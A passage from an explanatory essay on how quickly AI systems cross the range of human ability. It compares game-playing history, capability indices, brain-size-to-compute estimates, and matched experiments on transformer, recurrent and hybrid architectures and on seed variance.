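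Training, motivation and luck contribute to such differences, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so a tenfold difference in output doesn't imply a tenfold difference in anything about the brain. Examiners also choose competition problems that only some people can solve, so that they can rank the competitors. Even very similar minds would look diverse on problems chosen this way.

Differences between people look smaller on absolute measures. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on many capacities, including running, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good.

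The same data can make the range of human ability look narrow or wide, depending on whether one subtracts or divides. An experiment from the 1960s counted how many trials people and animals needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The difference between the children and the best learners was 622 trials, slightly less than the 710 between the monkeys and the children. But the human range is much the wider of the two when measured as a ratio, because the best learners were 5.5 times as fast as the children, who were only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. This is a single old experiment, and young children are a poor stand-in for the least able adults.

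### How long AI has taken to cross it

The record of AI progress in games avoids some of these difficulties. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and AI Impacts found that programs took roughly forty years to go from 1,300 to 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another program, Chinook, beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994. Progress was faster in the quiz show Jeopardy, where AI went from matching a weaker champion to surpassing the best in two or three years. However, AI Impacts guesses that covering the full range from beginner upwards would have taken at least a decade.

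AI did not move quickly through the range of human skill in any of these games. But the games are a small and unusual sample, and the number of years AI took depended on how many people were working on the problem and how fast computers were improving.

How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on when we start counting. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt looks at one training run of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best. Only the network's weights changed during the run, not its architecture. Finding a design and training method that could do this took decades, but the program then crossed the top of the human range in about a day. Both figures are correct, and they correspond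 to the inventor and the mechanic in Grace's example.

A more general test requires putting people and AI models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number for each model, and in 2026 researchers tried adding nine tiers of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. A single number didn't work well, because no single ranking could fit both people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

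The researchers therefore estimated four abilities instead of one. By late August 2026 the leading models had passed every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In agentic work, meaning long tasks such as software projects, they were about level with a skilled generalist, and on the current trend they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. They were projected to catch the experts in spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. The researchers estimated the fourth ability from older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the newest models, so that estimate is weak evidence of how those models compare with people.

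These estimates are based on sparse data. The average test-taker had scores on about six tests, and 94% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had no score. To get stable results, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human tiers differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

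The science result also needs careful interpretation, because the tests reward knowing many facts. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model 81%, which doesn't show that the model is the better chemist. Reaching expert scores also took large increases in training compute. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found that once training compute exceeds 10²⁴ operations, accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase. Guessing gives 25%, and the experts in the 2026 comparison scored 81%. At that rate, going from guessing to expert accuracy would take nearly five tenfold increases in compute.

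So there is no single date on which AI crosses the human range. If the forecasts for agentic work hold, AI will take about a year to go from the level of a skilled generalist to that of a committee of experts. That is much faster than it was in chess, and closer to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected, though far from instantaneous.

### The puzzle of brain size

*Scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that people differ in ability more than a comparison between brains and neural networks would suggest. In a network, each equal reduction in prediction error requires multiplying the size or the data by a constant factor, so doubling a network's size improves it only modestly. Returns also appear to be slow across species, where it takes many more neurons to make an animal noticeably more intelligent. Among humans, according to the paper, neither brain size nor the number of neurons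 varies even by a factor of two, so differences in size should produce only small differences in ability. But some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks, and a few savants have extraordinary memories or can do enormous calculations in their heads.

One possible resolution is that a small reduction in error makes many more tasks possible. Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten tasks become possible as a mind's prediction error falls from 3.0 to 2.0, and another hundred as it falls from 2.0 to 1.9. If two people have errors of 1.98 and 1.92, their errors differ by only 3%, but the second person can do 60 more tasks. This could happen because a mind learns the easy patterns first, and the remaining patterns are subtle and useful for hard problems. Scaling laws would then greatly understate what a larger network can do.

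Alternatively, the differences between people may really be tiny. There are a huge number of tasks that everyone can do, such as recognising a chair, and a huge number that nobody can do. Intelligence tests cover the small set in between, which some people can do and others can't. The essay treats this explanation as only part of the answer, because that small set includes tasks as important as inventing new technology.

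The differences could also have causes unrelated to size, such as Grace's harmful mutations. Mutations might, for example, make signals in the brain noisier. That would do little harm to a one-step task but a lot to a long chain of reasoning. If one person gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%, the first will get 40 steps in a row right 45% of the time and the second 13%. A noisier brain would also need longer to be sure of what it sees, which fits the finding that people with higher IQs tend to react faster.

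If this is correct, no living person reaches the full potential of a human-sized brain. In the invented example with 100 mutations, someone with none of them would score 100 points above average if the effects kept adding up. Forecasts that use brain size to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI would then give the amount needed for something considerably more intelligent than a human. AI might therefore match people sooner than these forecasts predict.

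Finally, people might have different brain architectures, some of which make better use of the same number of neurons. The essay argues that this is less likely. Large differences in architecture should show up in brain scans and sort people into distinct groups, whereas test scores vary smoothly and seem to reflect many small genetic effects that add together. Differences in fine wiring might escape the scans, and could explain savants better than they explain ordinary variation. The explanation it offers as a guess is a mixture of harmful mutations and a high density of tasks, with some exaggeration from the tests.

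Several commenters suggested that the list should include hyperparameters, which fall between size and architecture. These are settings that developers choose for training a network, such as how far each training step moves the weights. Genes may control similar settings in the brain, such as how the timing of two neurons' signals affects the connection between them. The author agreed that differences in these settings explain a smooth range of ability better than differences in architecture do. One difficulty is that large artificial networks usually tolerate small changes in their settings, though brains may be more sensitive.

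Kyle Walsh, who works in genetic epidemiology and neuroscience, proposed a related cause in the comments. If one person's synapses, the connections between neurons, recover 10% faster after firing, the effect might be much like having 10% more neurons, although a scan would show no difference. Walsh suspects that nearly all human brains run very similar models on hardware of varying quality.

Another commenter thought that people differ in their data because genes affect what they enjoy. This commenter's eight-year-old son, for example, thinks about mathematics whenever he can. The author replied that interest clearly affects particular skills, but that there is also a general ability that doesn't depend on interest.

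The most persuasive reply is that human brains differ in many ways besides size, including the insulation of their nerve fibres, their energy supply, their general health and their number of mutations. In a scaling study, researchers train the same network at several sizes and change as little else as possible. The commenter compared human variation to a scaling study in which every run has slightly random settings, each chip makes its own arithmetic errors, and random noise occasionally replaces a whole layer. Size would still matter in such a study, but its effect would be hard to see in individual runs. The effect of brain size is visible between species because averaging over many animals removes most of the noise.

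This removes much of the puzzle. A scaling law describes what happens when size or data changes and everything else stays the same. It doesn't imply that two brains or two networks of the same size will perform equally well.

### Converting human differences into compute

Several people have nevertheless tried to work out how much compute the human range is worth. Greenblatt's calculation starts from the modest correlation between brain size and IQ, which he takes to be about 0.3. A brain that is one SD larger than average has about 12% more volume, and its owner scores about 0.3 SDs higher. Multiplying a brain's size by 1.12 about 20 times makes it ten times as large. If each step adds 0.3 SDs, a tenfold increase adds

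20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs,

or 90 IQ points.

This assumes that brain volume corresponds to training compute. Developers with ten times as much compute usually split the increase about evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a larger network and more data. The network then becomes only about 3.2 times as large, because 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly ten. If brain volume corresponds to network size instead, the tenfold increase in compute amounts to ten steps rather than 20, which gives 3 SDs.

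Greenblatt lists other reasons for doubt. Larger brains may have more synapses per neuron, in which case 12% more volume would give more than 12% more compute. If the number of synapses grows with the square of the volume, the estimate is again about 3 SDs. For a case halfway between linear and quadratic growth, he gives 5 SDs, although the same arithmetic gives about 4. The estimate also depends on the correlation, and using the average of 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found lowers the original 6 SDs to 4.8.

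He gives more weight to evidence from AI models, which points to a lower number. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored higher by 0.5 SDs of human scores on the SAT, a test for American college applicants, by 1.2 on the LSAT, for law schools, and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on its predecessor by about 1 SD in competitive programming and mathematics. He thinks each step probably took about ten times as much effective compute in the later stage of training that rewards correct answers. His overall estimate is 1.2 SDs for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with very wide error bars. It assumes that part of the gain goes into running three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast.

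AlphaGo Zero implies an even higher figure, about 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Its cumulative compute less than tripled in the 25 hours it took to pass the best humans. Greenblatt warns that comparing two points in one training run can make progress look faster than it is, and notes that Go programs as a whole crossed the human range more slowly.

Another rough estimate, from 2026, is that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI ability by about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. People's chance of answering a typical intelligence-test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, and AI models' scores on a typical test rise from 10% to 90% over about one tenfold increase in effective compute. The estimate equates the two, and its weak point is the assumption that single questions and whole tests are comparable. Direct testing gives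 a lower number. On IQ questions kept offline, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training, the best models went from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. This is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs, or 18 points. But models find some of the questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which probably makes their scores rise more slowly than their underlying ability.

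Working in the other direction, tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, asks how much larger a genius's brain would have to be if size were the only cause of intelligence. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) Suppose that volume explains 5% of the variance in test scores. For size alone to produce all of it, people's brains would have to vary 1/√0.05 = 4.47 times as much as they do. Taking 17% as the actual SD of neuron counts, the stretched value is 76%. The most intelligent of ten billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above average, so this person would have

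1 + 0.76 × 6.5 ≈ 5.9

times the average number of neurons. For a transformer, making good use of six times as many weights takes about 36 times the training compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The table converts these estimates into time, on the assumptions that the best member of a large profession is 5 SDs above the median and that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Greenblatt estimated in 2025.

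| Basis of the estimate | SDs per tenfold increase | Time to go from median to best |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests taken by AI models (Redwood Research) | 1.2 | 3.5 years |
| Sharpness of test questions | 1.7 to 6.7 | 7 months to 2.5 years |
| Brain size, half of the increase spent on size (Redwood Research) | 3 | 1.4 years |
| Neuron counts (tickybob) | about 4 | 1 year |
| Brain size, all of the increase spent on size (Redwood Research) | 6 | 8 months |

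The times are only illustrative, because they mix standard deviations within a profession with those in the whole population, and because growth in compute may speed up or slow down. But AI crosses the upper half of the human range in a few years even in the slowest estimate. In the fastest, AI systems still spend several months better than most professionals but worse than the best.

### Why a correlation between people may not predict the effect of scaling

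The estimates based on brains use differences between people to predict the effect of making a system larger. That works only if people with larger brains are otherwise like everyone else, and Greenblatt notes that they may not be. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores in other ways, and someone with fewer harmful mutations may have both a larger brain and a better-functioning one. In either case, part of the 0.3 SDs does not come from size, and the calculation overestimates the gain from making a system larger.

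The human data may also understate the gains from scaling AI, because a person with a larger brain doesn't get correspondingly more experience, while developers can increase both a network's size and its training data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that a larger network helps only if the data contains ever rarer and harder patterns to learn, the architecture can represent them, and the training method stays stable. Some older methods of adjusting the weights were unstable, so enlarging a network that used them would have given disappointing results. The human data doesn't show whether a brain ten times its present size would meet these conditions.

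Even if the relationship between brain size and scores were purely causal, the extrapolation would be uncertain. Greenblatt multiplies the brain's size by 1.12 for each SD, while tickybob adds a fixed amount. Within the human range the two rules are almost the same, since two steps of 12% give an increase of 25% if multiplied and 24% if added. Further out they diverge. If tickybob had multiplied by 1.17 at each step instead of adding 17%, the genius would have needed 96 times as many neurons as the average person, not six. Measuring people could not show which rule is right, because nobody has a brain anywhere near that size.

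The SD is an awkward unit for the effect of brain size because it also depends on how much people differ in other ways. Suppose that 12% more brain volume adds 4.5 IQ points, which is 0.3 of an SD of 15. If schools, health and upbringing were more equal, so that everything else that affects scores varied only half as much, the SD of scores would fall to about 8.5 points. The extra volume would still add 4.5 points, but that would now be 0.53 SDs, and the same calculation would give nearly 11 SDs for a tenfold increase instead of 6.

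In a discussion of tickybob's estimate, the commenter niplav asked whether the causes of intelligence add together or multiply. If they multiply, one bad factor can ruin the result, and ability should be very unevenly distributed, with a long tail at the top. tickybob answered that test scores follow a bell curve, as they should if the causes add. But Mo Putera pointed out that the publishers of intelligence tests rescale the raw results to produce that curve. The bell shape therefore can't show how ability is distributed, and 15 IQ points at the top may represent a much larger difference in ability than 15 points in the middle.

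Raphael Roche made a simpler objection. A language model has the same number of artificial neurons before and after training, while its abilities go from nothing to very high, so the number of neurons can't be the main basis of those abilities. Roche expects that people differ mostly in how genes and experience have connected their neurons. Isolating the effect of size would require growing the same brain at two sizes with the same experiences. Researchers can't do that with people, but they routinely do something close to it with neural networks.

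## What changes when only the architecture changes

Researchers can train two networks on the same text, with the same amount of compute, and change only the architecture. This measures the effect of architecture directly, which comparisons between people can't do. Most of these experiments compare the transformer's attention with layers that have a fixed-size memory. Researchers can work out part of the outcome with simple arithmetic before training a model.

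### Two ways to remember a text

For each token it reads, an attention layer computes and stores a key, which is a list of numbers that works like a label, and a value, which is a list that holds the content. For each new token it also computes a third list, the query, compares it with all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The layer never overwrites anything, so it can still find a name from 20,000 tokens earlier, but its memory and the work for each new token grow with the length of the text.

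A recurrent layer stores only one block of numbers, called the state. After each token, it replaces the state with a new one computed from the old one, so the state has to contain anything the layer needs later. State-space models such as Mamba also work this way, but their design lets training process many tokens at once. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory that the two kinds of layer need in a model with 7 billion weights. After 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer needs about 512 megabytes, while a recurrent layer needs about one megabyte regardless of the text's length.

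### Why a fixed-size memory can't copy everything

Suppose a recurrent network must read a string of letters and then repeat it. After the string ends, the network's output depends only on its state. If two different strings leave it in the same state, it produces the same output for both and gets at least one of them wrong. It therefore can't copy more strings than it has states.

A state of *n* bits has 2^n possible values. Three bits give 8 states, but there are 16 four-letter strings of A and B, so the network fails on at least half of them. In general, an alphabet of *k* letters allows k^m strings of length *m*, and the network can copy at most a fraction 2^n / k^m of them. A random letter from a 26-letter alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, so a state of 1,000 bits can store 212 letters. With 220 letters, the best possible network would succeed about once in 18 billion attempts.

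*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size state can't reliably copy random strings that are too long for the state to store. Extra weights don't help, because they are the same for every string and can't record which one the model has just read. Ordinary English is predictable enough to compress, so a state of the same size can preserve much more of it.

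The same paper proves that a transformer with two layers can copy very long strings. The transformer takes the last few letters it has written, finds the same sequence in the original, and writes the letter that follows it there. This can go wrong only if the sequence occurs more than once in the original. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance that any six-letter sequence repeats is below 0.4%. This result is consistent with the counting argument, because the transformer's memory grows with the string.

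Such a limit may be too high to matter in practice. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So they also trained transformers and Mamba models, with about 160 million weights each, to copy random strings. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. Both kinds of model also learned the task when the training strings had at most 50 letters. On longer test strings, the transformers' accuracy declined gradually, while Mamba's fell to zero almost immediately. Mamba's state was large enough for strings just over 50 letters, since a model of the same size could learn to copy 300.

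### Where a running summary does better

In the shell game, someone repeatedly swaps two of five cups and the player has to keep track of them. A recurrent layer only needs to store the current arrangement and update it after every swap. There are 120 possible arrangements, so this takes 7 bits. An attention layer has access to all the swaps at once, but it has to combine them in the right order. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a long enough game it runs out of layers to do this. The proof of this assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, that some step-by-step problems can't be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps.

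Some recurrent models can't do it either. Suppose the state holds two numbers, *x* and *y*, one for each of two cups. A swap should turn (x, y) into (y, x). The original version of Gated DeltaNet, a popular recurrent layer, can at most replace both numbers with their average, which erases the difference between them. Doubling one term in its update rule makes a true swap possible. Mamba has a similar limitation.

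Merrill and colleagues tested this on small models that had to predict the results of short computer programs. With the doubled term, recurrent and hybrid models tracked swapped variables almost perfectly at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without that term, the recurrent model got 21% right after 64 updates, when guessing among the five values would give 20%. The transformer was nearly perfect at looking up one entry in a list of 128 zeros and ones, while the recurrent model scored 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a third task, which combined the two skills, the program swapped variables and then used one as a position in the list. Only the hybrid with the doubled term stayed close to perfect.

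The limit on tracking applies when a model has to answer immediately. If a transformer writes down the arrangement after each swap, it can read its notes back and do many short calculations instead of one long one. Leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so this limit matters less for them. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help a recurrent model recover a string its state has already lost, unless it can read the string again.

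### Matched training runs

These tasks isolate single skills, whereas most uses of a language model draw on many at once. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun et al., 2026) compares designs with about one billion weights on a broader set of tests. In one comparison, every model was trained on 60 billion tokens. In another, every model had the same compute, so designs that needed less compute per token could be trained on more text, up to 73 billion tokens. The averages below cover five standard tests of language and common sense. The last two columns show results for the equal-compute models after further training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on summarising government reports.

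| Architecture | Average, equal data | Average, equal compute | TriviaQA | Report summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 20.6 |
| Mamba | 52.3 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, separate layers of each kind | 53.3 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid, both kinds within some layers | 54.7 | 54.9 | 51.0 | 20.8 |

With equal data, the transformer's and Mamba's average scores on the standard tests were only 0.3 points apart, but the two architectures had different strengths. Mamba did much worse on TriviaQA and on the summaries, which require finding details in long documents, and slightly better on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages (55.6 against 54.7). Adding a few attention layers removed most of Mamba's weakness, and the first hybrid in the table has only two among its 13 layers.

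Small differences between averages may be due to chance. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that for models with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the random choices in a training run can move scores by 2 to 4 points. The gap of 0.3 points is much smaller than that, and the best hybrid's lead of 2.7 points would not be convincing by itself. However, hybrids also predicted text better than either pure design, and did so at 350 million weights too.

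To avoid this noise, Allen-Zhu trained models on artificial tasks that each require one skill. In one task, the model sees a shuffled list of links, such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C", and must name the item up to 16 steps along the chain without writing down the steps between. Another task measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store in its weights. Recurrent models stored about 40% more facts, but transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. The recurrent models did worse on chains because small errors in compressing and retrieving information accumulated, even though their states had far more room than they needed.

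All the models in that comparison had Canon layers, an extra component that mixes each token's numbers with those of the few tokens just before it. Adding Canon layers to an ordinary transformer at least doubled the length of the chains it could follow. So a small change within one family of architectures can matter as much as the choice between families. It is harder to say what this means for ordinary text, because when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on real data, every architecture failed even at two-step chains.

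The largest of these comparisons, by Merrill and colleagues, used about 6 trillion tokens. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. The attention layers they removed could look back only a limited distance. The resulting hybrid matched the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with 49% fewer tokens. After a later stage of pretraining on selected data, the hybrid outscored the transformer by 1.4 points in mathematics, 0.8 in programming, 2.3 on general questions, 3.6 on multiple-choice science questions and 3.1 on multiple-choice questions in other subjects.

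This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the hybrid had slightly more weights, and in the later stage it used a somewhat different data mixture and processed twice as much text at each training step. These differences may explain part of its lead, since before that stage it had been behind in programming and on general questions. The results also depended on the length of the text. In a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the transformer led by 95.8 to 92.8 at 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, with both models adapted to long texts by the same method, the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9.

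Comparisons of released models can be much more misleading. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (Mitra, Karami and colleagues, 2025) reports MMLU scores of 36.3% for a Mamba-2 model and 61.1% for a Qwen2.5 transformer of similar size. But different groups trained these models on different data, so architecture may account for very little of the 25-point gap.

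### Constants and exponents

A difference measured at one size may grow, shrink or stay the same as models get larger. Researchers predict which by fitting a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting new text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The constants A and B set the size of the errors from having too few weights and too little data, respectively. (A no longer stands for architecture here.) The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly these errors fall as N and D grow.

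An architecture can change a constant or an exponent. The table gives invented values of the last term, B/D^b, for three designs. It also shows how many times as much data the baseline would need to match each of the other two.

| Design | Error at 100 million tokens | Error at 1 trillion tokens | Data saving at baseline's 100 million | Data saving at baseline's 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
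| Baseline, 100/D^0.25 | 1.00 | 0.100 | – | – |
| Lower constant, 80/D^0.25 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Higher exponent, 200/D^0.30 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 2.1 times | 9.9 times |

In a small experiment, the two improved designs look equally good. The design with the lower constant saves the same fraction of the data at every scale, so a developer without it can match it by training on 2.4 times as much text. The advantage of the design with the higher exponent grows with scale.

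Merrill and colleagues fitted this law to transformers and hybrids with between 60 million and 1 billion weights, using the same data and training settings. Assuming exponents of 0.22 for all designs, they found that B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, with uncertainty ranges that didn't overlap. If the rest of the formula is the same for both, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22)).

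The calculation assumes that the exponents are equal, so it doesn't prove that they are. When the researchers let them vary, they could not detect a difference, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule one out. The projection to larger models is also uncertain. At 10²² operations of training compute, the hybrid's predicted error is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

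### Did the transformer's advantage grow with scale?

Before transformers, many language models used the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs, trained at a range of sizes, and finds that the transformer's advantage increases with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

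The fitted error above the unavoidable minimum is 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM and 86.2/C^0.093 for the transformer, where C is training compute. Setting the two expressions equal shows that an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations needs about 7 times as much compute as a transformer with the same error. Because of the small difference between the exponents, this ratio grows with the LSTM's compute, to about 49 at 10¹⁹ operations and about 340 at 10²².

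The largest of these ratios is a long extrapolation, since none of the networks had more than 30 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues used the same fits to estimate that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. Making the gap between the exponents a quarter smaller or larger changes this factor to 485 or 35,860, respectively. Little has been published on how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Some earlier studies of other systems found that architecture hardly affects the exponents, though one study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

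The same experiments included a transformer with several components from around 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for a modern one. When the researchers tested later improvements one at a time, most saved less than half of the compute. On this evidence, replacing the LSTM with the transformer may have changed how quickly models improve with scale, while many later refinements of the transformer mainly reduced the compute needed by a constant factor.

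### The Capability Convergence Hypothesis

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* offers a general explanation for these results. It proposes that, with a fixed budget for processing each token, a model's abilities depend on how it can access earlier information. In this account, a model needs both a compact state that it updates as it reads and a store where it can look up exact details. The paper predicts that successful designs will converge on hybrids that have both.

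Good evidence supports the need for exact storage. In one experiment, small networks had to memorise pairs of items and recall one item when given the other. A recurrent network with a state of 64 numbers failed 99.4% of the time. Adding one attention layer reduced its error to zero. The budgets were not equal, as the paper acknowledges, because the attention layer also added a memory that grows with the text.

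Networks with larger states remembered more pairs before they failed. Their failures fit the counting argument if each number in the state holds about 0.39 bits, far less than the 16 or 32 bits computers usually use to store a number. Trained networks may therefore run out of usable memory long before they reach the theoretical limit. The result also qualifies the paper's claim that capability comes from the structure of access and not from scale, since a larger state lets a recurrent network recall more.

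The evidence that a model needs both kinds of access is weaker. In a task that combined exact recall with tracking a changing state, the hybrid succeeded in every training run, and no other design met the paper's standard for success. But one run of a purely recurrent network also solved the task, so the experiment shows only that the hybrid learned it more reliably. For another of the paper's predictions, the effect went in the opposite direction.

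The paper presents the claim that the whole field is converging on hybrids as a conjecture. Several openly available model families, including Qwen and Kimi, now have hybrid versions. But hybrids also need less compute to run on long texts, which could explain the trend even if they had no special abilities. The strict form of the hypothesis excludes models that write out intermediate steps. It also excludes external tools, although a recurrent model that can search a set of documents can look up exact text stored outside the network.

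Even if hybrids take over, they may not all be good at the same things. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proved that every order of attention and recurrent layers has a task on which it needs less memory than any other order of the same depth. Suppose a model reads 1,000 random items, each with 1,000 possible values, then a request for one of them, then a long stretch of blanks, and must answer at the end. The attention layer can look back only about 1,000 tokens. If the attention layer comes first, it finds the item when the request arrives, and the recurrent layer needs only about 10 bits to carry the answer across the blanks. If the recurrent layer comes first, it has to carry nearly all the items, which takes about 10,000 bits.

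In experiments on a task of this type, the model with the best order always answered correctly, while the next best was right less than 50% of the time. The proof uses tasks built to favour a particular order, so it doesn't show how much order matters in ordinary work, where a model handles a mix of many tasks.

### Limits, costs and similar scores

Architecture also affects how much time, energy and memory a model uses. Mitra and colleagues found that transformers were up to 1.9 times as fast as state-space models on short inputs. At about 57,000 tokens, the state-space models were up to four times as fast, and one of them used 370 joules, compared with 1,492 for a transformer. On a consumer graphics card, the transformers ran out of memory at around 65,000 tokens, while state-space models handled up to 220,000. A developer might reasonably choose one architecture over the other for these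 reasons, even if both gave equally good answers.

The experiments support part of the inference from a shared architecture, because models with the same architecture share some limits. No model with a state of 1,000 bits can reliably copy 220 random letters from memory, regardless of who trains it or on what data. But most standard tests don't come near such limits. On those tests, a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text scored almost the same, so similar scores don't require a shared architecture. If one design is less efficient than another only by a constant factor, its developer can also catch up by using more data or compute.

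## How much models with the same architecture differ

Two models with the same architecture can still differ in their random seed, training data, developer and post-training. To measure these effects, researchers train one architecture repeatedly and change one factor at a time. The resulting differences range from half a point on an average of many tests to more than 60 points on a single skill. The larger this variance within an architecture, the less reliably one can infer that models sharing it have similar capabilities.

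### Repeating a training run

Changing only the random seed shows how much chance contributes to the differences between models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new versions of the Pythia transformer at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, adding to the existing model at each size. All fifty models were trained on the same collection of English text, about 300 billion tokens. They differed only in their starting weights and in how the documents were shuffled into batches.

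Accuracy on multiple-choice tests depended on a model's size and hardly at all on its seed. Only two runs were outliers, meaning that they scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one test. Both had 410 million weights, and both had sudden jumps in prediction error during training. On the hardest tests, every model scored close to chance, so those tests couldn't have revealed a difference between seeds.

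The runs agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. They disagree on more than a third of the questions despite having almost the same score.

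Runs of the same design can have similar total scores but differ on many individual questions. Suppose every run gets the same 400 of 1,000 questions right and the same 200 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 400 right. The average run gets 600 right, with a standard deviation of 10, or one percentage point. But for any two runs, there will be about 200 questions that only one of them gets right.

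Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because a model can become much less confident without changing its choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that five of the runs at each size gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible tokens *s* of

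p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, it is about 0.23.

The similarity between runs rose and fell during training. For the first 16 steps, the runs agreed because they all still gave every token about the same probability. Up to step 256, they learned how common each token is, which is the same for every run, and their predictions became very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context, and their predictions became much less alike. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly grew more alike again, while those of the smallest models finished training about as far apart as they had started.

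Prediction error fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. Two models can both improve on a crude guess by using different clues, and then they disagree more than they did at first. By the end of training, runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words they ended up further apart than at the start. The test used only 4,662 tokens of English, and no model had more than 410 million weights, so it doesn't show how far the larger models would eventually converge.

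### Stable averages, unstable abilities

Studies of larger models seem to conflict on how much training runs differ. Allen-Zhu, whose comparison of architectures found swings of 2 to 4 points between runs, trained a 1.3-billion-weight transformer from eight seeds. Its benchmark scores varied substantially even when the order of the data stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed. But Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a 3-billion-weight transformer from three seeds and got averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a spread of half a point.

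Part of the explanation is that Allen-Zhu looked at single benchmarks, while the half-point figure is an average over ten. Yamaguchi and colleagues also averaged each score over six points in the second half of training, which smooths out temporary ups and downs. Their runs processed about ten times as much text at each training step, which makes each step less random. The two studies agree on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. Allen-Zhu found that its scores were relatively stable, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that they varied by only 0.7 points.

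Averages are stable because a run that is unlucky on one test is often lucky on another. If *k* tests each have a standard deviation σ between seeds, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

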